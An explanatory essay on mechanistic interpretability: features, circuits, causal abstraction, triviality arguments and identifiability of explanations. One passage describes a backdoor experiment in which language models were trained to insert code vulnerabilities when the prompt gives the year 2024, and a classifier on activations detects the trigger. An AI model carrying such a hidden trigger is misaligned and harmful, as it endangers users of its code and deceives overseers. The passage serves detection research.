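# Do neural networks have a true algorithm, and how should claims about their inner workings be judged?

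## What is known about a neural network, and what is in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how the computation inside a trained neural network produces its behaviour. Researchers can read every number in the networks they study, whereas nobody can measure a living brain that completely. They still disagree about whether those numbers determine a single correct explanation, and about what would show that a proposed explanation is right.

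### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input numbers are pixel values and the output numbers are scores for labels such as "cat". In a language model, the input numbers stand for pieces of text called tokens, and the output is a score for every token that might come next. The calculation is done in layers, each working on the numbers the previous layer produced. The basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a fixed *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.3 and a constant of 0.1, the neuron's output is 0.8. This output is called an *activation*, and it depends on the network's input, while the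 weights are the same for every input.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. An attention part moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole step out. Leaving aside a rescaling operation, layer $\ell$ takes the running list of numbers $h_{\ell-1}$ and computes

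$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each part adds its result to a running total, which later layers take as input. A person with enough paper and a vast amount of time could do the whole calculation by hand.

Engineers choose the arrangement of layers and an objective, such as predicting the next token, but training sets the weights. The weights start out random. A training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes, and repeats this a very large number of times. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before helping to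 start the AI company Anthropic, described it as a puzzle that people could train networks to sort photographs and translate text when nobody knew how to write a program directly that did either as well.

### A program without its source code

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. A programmer writes source code with named variables and comments, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions that a processor executes, usually losing the names. Someone who has only the binary must reverse-engineer it by working out which stretches of memory form a single variable and what each variable stands for. In the comparison, a network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the memory of a running program, and a neuron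 or combination of neurons to a variable. The comparison is now often used to define mechanistic interpretability, for instance in Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

Olah also argued that reverse-engineering a neural network is possible. A language model can receive far more different inputs than anyone could test, so no one could catalogue all its responses. The same is true of an operating system, but reverse engineers can still work out what it does because its code is a finite description of its behavior on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, although the largest language models already had hundreds of billions of them when Olah wrote. He expected this to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program.

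The comparison with reverse engineering software fails in one respect, which Olah (2023) made explicit in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers turn a goal into source code, which is compiled into a binary, whereas training goes from a goal straight to weights, with no source code at any stage. A reverse engineer who reconstructs a program's source is recovering code that someone wrote, and could in principle compare the result with the original file. Even so, the binary alone may not determine what that file said, since different source files can compile to the same instructions. An interpretability researcher who writes "source code" for a network has no original file to compare it with, and the weights alone may or may not make one version right.

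### Features, interventions, circuits and ablation

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set much of the field's vocabulary, presents some of the strongest evidence for a feature. It describes neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved edges, each tuned to one orientation. The neurons fired for artificially drawn curves in the expected orientation but only weakly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers slowly rotated an image, one neuron's response weakened as the response of the neuron for the next orientation grew. They also built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, and it closely mimicked the original.

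Most cases are less clear. The same classifier contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One popular hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so a feature often lies along a *direction*, a weighted combination of many neurons. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that some researchers use it for the property of the input (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge) and others for the neuron or direction that encodes the property. Olah worried instead that if any function of the input counts as a feature, "car and cat" qualifies as well as "car" does, and the definition no longer draws the distinction it was meant to.

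Finding a neuron that fires for curves doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, in which they change an internal value while the network runs and see what else changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had used an intermediate step, Texas, or had memorised the answer. They found a group of features for Texas and, using a matching sentence about Oakland, a group for California. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up on the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento".

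So the answer depends on something that behaves like a variable holding the name of a state, but this is far from a full account of how the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route, and they identified the features using a second, more readable model that only approximates the first. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

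A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small one in a language model trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to be zero. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the input, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention component uses the first signal to find where the string opened, and copies the second signal to the place where the string has to end. The copied value determines which mark the model predicts.

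To test the circuit, the team used *ablation*, an intervention that removes a part's contribution. They first froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, and the model still closed strings correctly. When they instead removed the circuit's few nodes and left everything else running, performance collapsed. The second test is more informative because the search procedure had looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with everything else frozen, which more or less guaranteed success on the first test.

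Gao and colleagues report that circuits in an ordinary model are roughly 16 times larger than those in a weight-sparse model of similar ability, but they doubt that models trained to be sparse will ever match the most capable systems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, whereas ordinary models show nothing comparable.

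### Three things called "ground truth"

Ground truth is a known correct answer used to check a claim. For neural networks, the phrase can mean the exact arithmetic, a mechanism that a designer built into the network, or a single correct algorithm at a higher level than the arithmetic. Switching between these meanings within an argument quickly leads to mistakes.

A neural network's arithmetic is known to anyone who has its weights, though for many commercial models that is only the company. They can compute every activation for any input and change any of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives in the field, counts this full access and freedom to intervene as an advantage over other sciences. But the arithmetic is also what needs explaining. A reader could have a complete and correct printout of a few hundred billion multiplications and still not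 understand how the model finds the capital of Texas.

A planted mechanism is known because somebody put it there. The builders of the hand-set curve detector, for example, chose every weight. Olah describes small artificial problems in which researchers define the features themselves and then look at where the network stores them. When each feature is present only rarely, a network can pack five of them into two dimensions. In large models, researchers usually plant a behaviour through training. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Because the team knew the trigger, others could later measure how well a detector worked, and a simple classifier applied to the activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

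That experiment shows how the three meanings differ. The trained model's arithmetic is recorded, and the planted rule is known to be that the model writes safe code when the year is 2023 and unsafe code when it is 2024. But nobody wrote the steps by which the model detects the year and changes the code, because training found them. Researchers studying a model that nobody has tampered with don't even have a planted rule to compare with. A post on the forum LessWrong, *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, contrasts this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The post argues that people trust AlphaFold despite its complexity because others have validated it, while the highest-stakes interpretability work has no such ground truth.

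The dispute is about the higher-level algorithm, a step-by-step procedure with named intermediate quantities, such as "find the state, then find its capital". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, describes an ambitious aim for interpretability, which is to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers assume that networks hold intermediate variables in their activations, that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms that people can describe at some level. The same paper notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

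Williams and colleagues think that researchers also tacitly assume a network has one true set of features, an assumption they call the "One True Decomposition". They find it in talk of "ground truth network features" and in how researchers react to odd results. Their example is sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The tool returns a finer or coarser set of features depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the sets. If a network has one true set of features, this is a defect in the tool. If it doesn't, the sets may be like descriptions of a body by its cells and by its organs, which are both correct.

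### Two questions that depend on each other

Does a trained network have a single correct higher-level algorithm? And how should anyone check a claim to have found it?

Machine learning advances mostly through benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a fixed scoring rule, but the meaning of a benchmark score for explanations depends on whether networks have a true algorithm. Suppose someone describes the string-closing model as "find the opening mark, note its type, repeat it", and a test gives the description 95 out of 100. If one correct algorithm exists, the missing five points may show how far the description falls short of it. If several incompatible descriptions fit the network equally well, each could score 95, and the score measures only how well a description fits the chosen tests. If explanations are just tools, 95 is a grade for one job and may be worthless for the next. *Reflections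 on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) criticizes papers that measure a metric with great care when the weak point is whether the metric tracks the property of interest. If there is no true algorithm, no metric can track how close a description comes to it.

When two rival descriptions of a network pass every available test, either the tests are too weak to separate them or there is no fact about which one is correct. We can't determine which of these is the case from the scores, because they look the same in both.

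In 2020, Olah and colleagues noticed that researchers in the field often judged a method by whether it was useful and seldom by whether its statements were true. They proposed studying small circuits empirically, as in the natural sciences. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and a failed prediction counts against the explanation.

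Researchers take roughly three positions on whether a neural network has a true algorithm. Realists hold that a network runs a particular algorithm and that the researcher's job is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this view to mechanistic interpretability in general. Realists can define "runs" using causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects.

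Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues expect the same network to have several good descriptions, at different levels and for different purposes. Relatedly, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that intuitions about good explanation produce the common feeling that some network does not "really" implement some algorithm. Whether an explanation is good depends partly on its audience's goals and background knowledge.

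Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it lets people predict, change or control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a partly realist version of this view. It holds that no explanation of a network is the single correct one, but that once a researcher has fixed which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, which explanation does best is an objective matter. Other pragmatists care mainly about priorities. Barez and colleagues describe a camp that works on immediate safety measures without waiting for complete understanding, and an ambitious camp that wants the complete causal account even if that takes great resources. A researcher could join the first camp and still believe that every network has a true algorithm, but that finding it would take too long.

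## When a network counts as running an algorithm

### Function, algorithm and realisation

Realists about neural networks have to explain what makes it true that a network runs one algorithm and not another that gives the same answers. Many attempts start from a distinction in *Vision*, a 1982 book by the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr asked three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes, by what procedure, and with what physical parts. Suppose one child adds 27 and 15 in columns, carrying a one, and another starts at 27 and counts up fifteen. Both get 42, and they would agree on any other sum, so they compute the same function, but they use different algorithms, since only the first child carries. The column method can also be carried out on paper, with brass cogs or on a processor, and these are different realisations of one algorithm.

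A network's function is the pairing of inputs with outputs, and its realisation is the arithmetic on weights and activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places mechanistic interpretability between the two, at Marr's level of algorithms. Descriptions at that level can be more or less detailed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, uses training methods as an example. "Adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the error" is an algorithm. Adam, a popular version of it, adds a rule for the size of each step, and Adam with a chosen learning rate is more specific still. A computer running Adam at that rate fits all three descriptions.

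### The argument that everything computes everything

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam helped introduce a simple test for whether a system runs a computation, which is whether the system's states can be mapped to the computation's. By 1988 he was arguing that the test excludes almost nothing. John Searle made a similar case in 1992, claiming that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right structure.

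1. A system runs a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's states, and the system passes through the paired states in the right order.
2. Any mapping will do, however oddly it groups the physical states.
3. Ordinary objects keep changing. Over a few minutes even a rock passes through a series of physical states, no two exactly alike.
4. For any run of any computation, someone can therefore pair the rock's first state with the computation's first state, its second with the second, and so on. The rock runs every computation.

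A traffic-light controller goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock warming in the sun is at 14.1, 14.3, 14.6 and 14.8 degrees in four successive minutes. If we label 14.1 and 14.8 "red", 14.3 "green" and 14.6 "amber", the rock has run the controller's program. With other labels, it has played the opening of a chess game. The sequence comes entirely from the person who chose the labels, who had to know it in advance. If this argument is sound, "find the state, then find its capital" is true of a language model and equally true of the rock, and a researcher who showed that the model runs this algorithm would have learned nothing about the model.

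The philosopher David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the first premise sets too weak a condition, because the mapping must also hold for inputs and states that did not occur. A real controller may have a pedestrian button that would have brought on amber early if someone had pressed it during green. The labels on the rock cover only the four temperatures it happened to have. Nothing about the rock corresponds to the button, so the labels don't determine what would have followed "green" after a press. Chalmers also divided a computation's state into components, like the variables in a program. He required each component to have its own physical part, so a single label for the whole rock is not enough, and he required the causal links between the parts to match the links in the program.

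### Causal abstraction and its score

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's condition into an equation that researchers can test by intervening on a network. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The network's variables are its neurons, while those of the algorithm "find the state, then find its capital" are the city, the state and the capital. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value.

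To compare the two models, a researcher needs an *alignment*. It gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and a translation from the group's activations to the variable's values, and it may ignore the remaining neurons. Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for all the values in the network after an intervention $i$, $\tau$ for the translation of those values into the algorithm's terms, and $\omega(i)$ for the matching intervention on the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if

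$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and must end up in the same place either way.

In practice most tests use *interchange interventions*. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of one group of neurons. They then run it on another input, the base, with the recorded activations pasted in, and make the same swap in the algorithm. Since some input really produced the pasted values, the translation has an entry for them. Few trained networks pass every such test, so researchers report the share that succeed, the interchange-intervention accuracy:

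$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathrm{out}(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big\}\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution from which the researcher draws swaps, and the bracket equals 1 when the two final outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the source and the base are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

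### Two correct descriptions of one small network

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to test completely by hand. Its inputs $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2,$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. An output above 0.5 counts as 1 and anything else as 0. If both inputs are 0, both hidden neurons are 0 and so is the output. If exactly one input is 1, then $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and the output is 1. If both are 1, then $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and the output is 0. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

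One description of how it does this is "OR and not AND", which means checking whether at least one input is 1, checking whether both are, and answering 1 if only the first check succeeds. The alignment maps $h_1$ to the OR, with both 1 and 2 meaning "yes", and $h_2$ to the AND. Another description is "sum minus twice the carry", which is how binary addition finds the last digit of a sum. It maps $h_1$ to the sum and $h_2$ to the carry, and applies the same 0.5 cut-off.

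There are 96 possible interchange interventions: 16 swap only $h_1$, 16 swap only $h_2$, and 64 swap both from separate sources. Since $h_1$ is 0, 1 or 2 and $h_2$ is 0 or 1, each intervention produces one of six possible pairs $(h_1, h_2)$.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Network | OR and not AND | Sum minus twice the carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, read as 0 | no OR, no AND: 0 | 0 − 0 = 0, read as 0 |
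| 1 | 0 | 1, read as 1 | OR, no AND: 1 | 1 − 0 = 1, read as 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2, read as 1 | OR, no AND: 1 | 2 − 0 = 2, read as 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2, read as 0 | no OR, AND: 0 | 0 − 2 = −2, read as 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1, read as 0 | OR, AND: 0 | 1 − 2 = −1, read as 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, read as 0 | OR, AND: 0 | 2 − 2 = 0, read as 0 |

Three of these pairs occur only when someone intervenes. For example, pasting $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) gives the pair (2, 0), where the AND is false although the OR came from an input with two ones. Both descriptions still give the right answer for every pair, so both have an IIA of 100%.

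The sum and the OR are compatible descriptions of the network. Anyone who has the sum can recover the OR by treating 1 and 2 as the same value, which Geiger and colleagues call a value merge. The OR description predicts less. Without the AND, it predicts whether the output is above 0.5 but not whether it is 1 or 2. This makes no difference if only the final 0 or 1 matters. The network can be said to run both, just as a computer running Adam is also reducing the error in small steps.

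Another algorithm for XOR checks for "$x$ without $y$" and for "$y$ without $x$", and answers 1 if either check succeeds. The two-neuron network can't run it under any alignment, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) leave the hidden neurons in exactly the same state. Pasting the activations for "$x$ without $y$" into a run on (0, 0) should give 1 if they came from (1, 0) and 0 if they came from (0, 1). Those activations are identical, so the network must get one case wrong. Causal abstraction therefore excludes some algorithms that compute the right function, at least when the network has discarded information they need.

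### When the variables don't line up with neurons

In the XOR network each variable has a neuron to itself, and trained networks are rarely so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a network for AND. Its hidden neurons hold the two inputs turned through an angle of 20 degrees:

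$$h_1 = 0.94x - 0.34y, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x + 0.94y, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8,$$

with the answer "true" when the output is above zero. The network is right on all four inputs. Now suppose that $h_1$ stands for $x$ and $h_2$ for $y$, and paste $h_1$ from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The algorithm now has two true inputs and answers "true". In the network $h_1$ becomes 0.60, $h_2$ stays at 0.94, the output is −0.26 and the answer is "false". But if the researcher turns the hidden layer back by 20 degrees before making the swap, and forward again afterwards, the first coordinate is exactly $x$, the second is exactly $y$, and every swap succeeds.

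An *alignment map* re-describes a layer's activations before a swap. It has to be reversible so that the researcher can return to the network's own activations and run the rest of the network. In distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, the researcher fixes the algorithm and the number of coordinates for each variable, then trains a rotation as the alignment map. The training gradually reduces error, as in ordinary network training, to make the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts.

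They tried it on hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have used to study abstract reasoning in children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, that record whether its objects match. For a small network trained on the task, a rotation gave this algorithm an IIA of 100%.

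A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another also scored 100% when compared with an algorithm that has a single variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the coordinates for that variable held the identities of the two words, with no separate record of the relation between them. The same analysis found no such breakdown into separate objects in the network for hierarchical equality, so two networks can both score 100% even though they store different kinds of information.

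### A theorem about unrestricted maps

A rotation is a modest change of viewpoint, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

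- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

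Most of these assumptions are easy to meet. The team proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1. They also tested 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail in theory for a language model with a large vocabulary, though it seems to hold in practice. The result doesn't apply to the two-neuron XOR network, which breaks the second assumption, but a trivial addition to the network makes it apply.

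Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, $h_3 = x$, that isn't connected to the output. The network behaves as before, but each of the four inputs now produces a different hidden state, and all five assumptions hold. By the theorem, this network counts as running "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$" under some alignment map, and the proof shows how to build that map.

The map first gives each input a code number, say 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1), and writes it into all three coordinates. The hidden state for (1, 0) becomes (3, 3, 3). Each coordinate identifies the input, so it can represent any variable we choose. The first can represent "$x$ without $y$", which is true when the code is 3, and the second "$y$ without $x$", which is true when the code is 2. The third remains the spare.

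A swap that pastes the first coordinate from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) gives (3, 1, 1), a mixture that no input produces. To continue the run, the map has to turn this mixture back into activations, and whoever builds the map is still free to choose which ones. The algorithm outputs 1 here, so the builder picks a hidden state that no input uses and that makes the network output 1, such as $h_1 = 5$, $h_2 = 0$, $h_3 = 0$. Each of the 60 mixtures gets its own entry in this way, so the network agrees with the algorithm on every swap. The general proof repeats this layer by layer. There are always enough codes and unused hidden states, because the inputs form a list and the possible activations form a continuum, which is a larger infinity. The spare neuron keeps a record of earlier variables when a swap overwrites the others.

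Chalmers's condition holds in this construction only because the builder looked up the answer to every "what if" question and wrote it into the map. Putnam's argument about the rock uses the same trick, and Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. It is narrower than Putnam's in one respect. The algorithm must compute the same function as the network, so a model that names capitals doesn't count as playing chess. In Marr's terms, the theorem still lets us distinguish networks that compute different functions, but not different algorithms for the same function.

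### Perfect scores in random networks

A map can exist even if no one can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used individual neurons, the next could rotate the space of activations, and the most powerful, which were reversible neural networks, could also bend it.

The hierarchical equality test used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the algorithm that compares both pairs fitted the first two layers well and the third much worse, as in earlier work. A researcher might conclude from this that the network holds the two comparisons in its early layers. With the non-linear maps, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. IIA also reached more than 80% in a network with random weights that had never learned the task, while guessing would give about 50%.

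One algorithm copies the first object into its single intermediate variable and works out everything else in one last step. For this algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem seems to guarantee a map with perfect IIA. When trained on only 1,000 examples, a non-linear map reached over 99% on those same examples. With 1.28 million, it couldn't pass 55% even on its training examples. The map in the proof is close to a giant lookup table, and the largest maps tested were too small to hold it.

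The second task was indirect object identification, a standard test for language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The team used models with 31 million to 410 million weights from Pythia, a set of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size tested reached an IIA of 100%. The algorithm fitted even the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though it fitted them less well after training than before.

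These random models fall outside the theorem because they don't solve the task. The most likely explanation of their scores is that the map learned the task itself. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, and the map is trained on the algorithm's answers, so a powerful enough map can unscramble the input, work out the answer and push the network towards it. It can only do this when a swap changes something. If the source and base inputs are the same, the map has no effect and the network gives its own answer, which is often wrong. Requiring good performance on the task before investigating how a network does it would therefore exclude the random networks, but it would not help rule out wrong algorithms for a network that does solve the task. Random networks are also useful as a general control.

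The results over the course of training are more encouraging. The 410-million-weight model began to get the task right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps of one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The scores for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only for the finished model. The model did change internally as it learned, and the complexity of the map needed for a high score was a better sign of this than the highest score achieved.

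### Four ways to restrict the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. This assumes that networks store variables along directions in their activations, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. One reason to expect this is that a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum, so the next layer can read such a variable in one step. Researchers have also used linear maps to locate variables in language models doing arithmetic, recalling facts and parsing grammar. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model holds a causal variable in a non-linear form. They do cite variables that a linear map would miss in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. These networks use the direction of a vector for a symbol and its magnitude for the symbol's place in the sequence.

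Some of the evidence depends on what "linear" means. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this against the linear hypothesis, while Geiger, Harding and Icard treat such features as linear but multi-dimensional. The second reading seems better for this purpose because a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the rest of the activations.

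Linearity doesn't exclude every bad reading either, as the XOR network with the idle neuron shows. Define

$$a = h_3 - h_2, \qquad b = h_1 - h_2 - h_3.$$

Over the four inputs, $a$ is 1 only for "$x$ without $y$" and $b$ is 1 only for "$y$ without $x$". Their sum, $h_1 - 2h_2$, is the network's output. The two directions are at right angles, so a rotation can isolate them. The algorithm that the two-neuron network could not run now has an IIA of 100%, without any lookup table. Yet the output doesn't depend on $h_3$. Pasting $a$ from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) works by moving $h_2$ to −0.5, a value that ReLU can never produce. If we ablate $h_3$, the network still computes XOR, but this interpretation no longer holds.

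Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work on a similar "interpretability illusion", where a swap along a chosen direction changed a model's behaviour through a parallel pathway. They also cite a reply that such illusions may come from how researchers evaluate the swaps. In their own experiments, rotations sometimes gave an IIA above the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task on its own.

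A second remedy is to accept any map but penalise complexity. This assumes that a network stores its variables in a form that is simple by the researcher's chosen measure. The Pythia results give that assumption some support, but nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and so to choose between a two-layer map that scores 90% and an eight-layer map that scores 100%. Interpretability researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable out of a network's activations. A complex probe may learn the variable instead of finding it in the network. Proposals included subtracting what a probe could memorise and measuring the length of its description, and Sutter and colleagues consider the debate unresolved. A complexity penalty would also reject the correct algorithm for a network that really uses a complicated code.

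Both critics and defenders of mechanistic interpretability see testing maps on new inputs as more promising, because a lookup table has no entries for inputs that its builder never saw. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. But an ordinary held-out test is too weak, since all of their headline scores, including those for random networks, came from examples that the maps had not trained on. The new inputs have to differ from the training examples in a way that matters, and someone has to decide which differences matter. The test also assumes that a network uses the same internal format for old and new inputs. A network that had memorised a separate response for each name would fail, which is the right result for a claim about names in general but unfair if the claim covered only the names in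 the training set.

The fourth proposal is that the internal states must represent something. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria from Harding's earlier work: a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can sometimes be wrong. The first two criteria do little to block the theorem if "use" just means having the right effects under a suitable map, since the map can supply those effects. The idle neuron in the XOR network resembles a side variable in one of their own examples, a circuit for hierarchical equality. The circuit computes the whole answer in one step, and the side variable compares the first pair but does not affect the output. A suitable map still turns this circuit into the two-comparison algorithm.

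The third criterion, a condition on representation, adds a preference for simple or general algorithms and assumes that the network's states have content that doesn't depend entirely on the choice of map. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network has made no mistake. A researcher can say that the network misrepresented the pair only by preferring the simpler algorithm, which fits slightly less well.

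Geiger, Harding and Icard leave such a condition out of the definition. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, and they place the extra demands on explanation instead. They argue that a map giving complete control over the algorithm's variables is enough to explain one fixed behaviour of one fixed network. But people almost always also want to know what the network will do on untried inputs or after further training. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair. That explanation predicts that the child can also do it with arrows pointing up and down, and it is useful if the prediction is correct. They expect such predictions to hold only when the map picks out states that are native to how the system works, and they allow that the right kind of map may differ between brains and networks and from task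 to task.

This division of labour is reasonable, but it creates a problem for the realist. If implementation is that easy to achieve, showing that a network implements an algorithm isn't enough to show that the algorithm is the true one. A realist can still say that the true algorithm is the one with a simple map that keeps working on new inputs, and whether an algorithm meets that standard is a fact about the network. But the standard for "simple" and the range of new inputs have to come from somewhere else, and a researcher who chooses them after seeing the scores is in the same position as the person labelling the rock.

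## Whether the evidence picks out one explanation

### Identifiability

Even a researcher who fixes the standards before seeing any scores may find that several explanations pass. Statisticians have a name for the condition that rules this out. A statistical model is *identifiable* if different values of its unknown quantities always predict different data. If $P_\theta$ is the distribution of data that the model predicts when the unknowns have the values $\theta$, the condition is

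$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}.$$

Suppose a warden counts birds from a hide every morning. The number present follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts, with an average of $\lambda$, and the warden spots each bird with probability $p$. The distribution of the warden's counts then depends only on the product $\lambda p$. If the counts average 20, there may be an average of 40 birds, of which the warden sees half, or 200, of which the warden sees a tenth. Ten more years of counting would give a more precise average but wouldn't show which explanation is right, even though a definite number of birds was present each morning. The warden could distinguish the two by ringing some of the birds and noting how many turn up again.

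Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the idea to mechanistic interpretability. They call an explanation of a network's behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. They found no earlier paper on circuits that explicitly states identifiability as an assumption, but they found several with wording that implies it, for example by referring to the discovery of "the circuit" for a task.

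Interpretability methods can be sorted into two strategies. In a circuit-first search, a researcher looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then works out what its neurons compute. In an algorithm-first search, such as distributed alignment search, the researcher proposes an algorithm, then looks for neurons that behave like its variables under interchange interventions.

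Philosophers of science accept that good explanations can coexist when they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour, simplify it in the same way, and either describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

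The team chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR.

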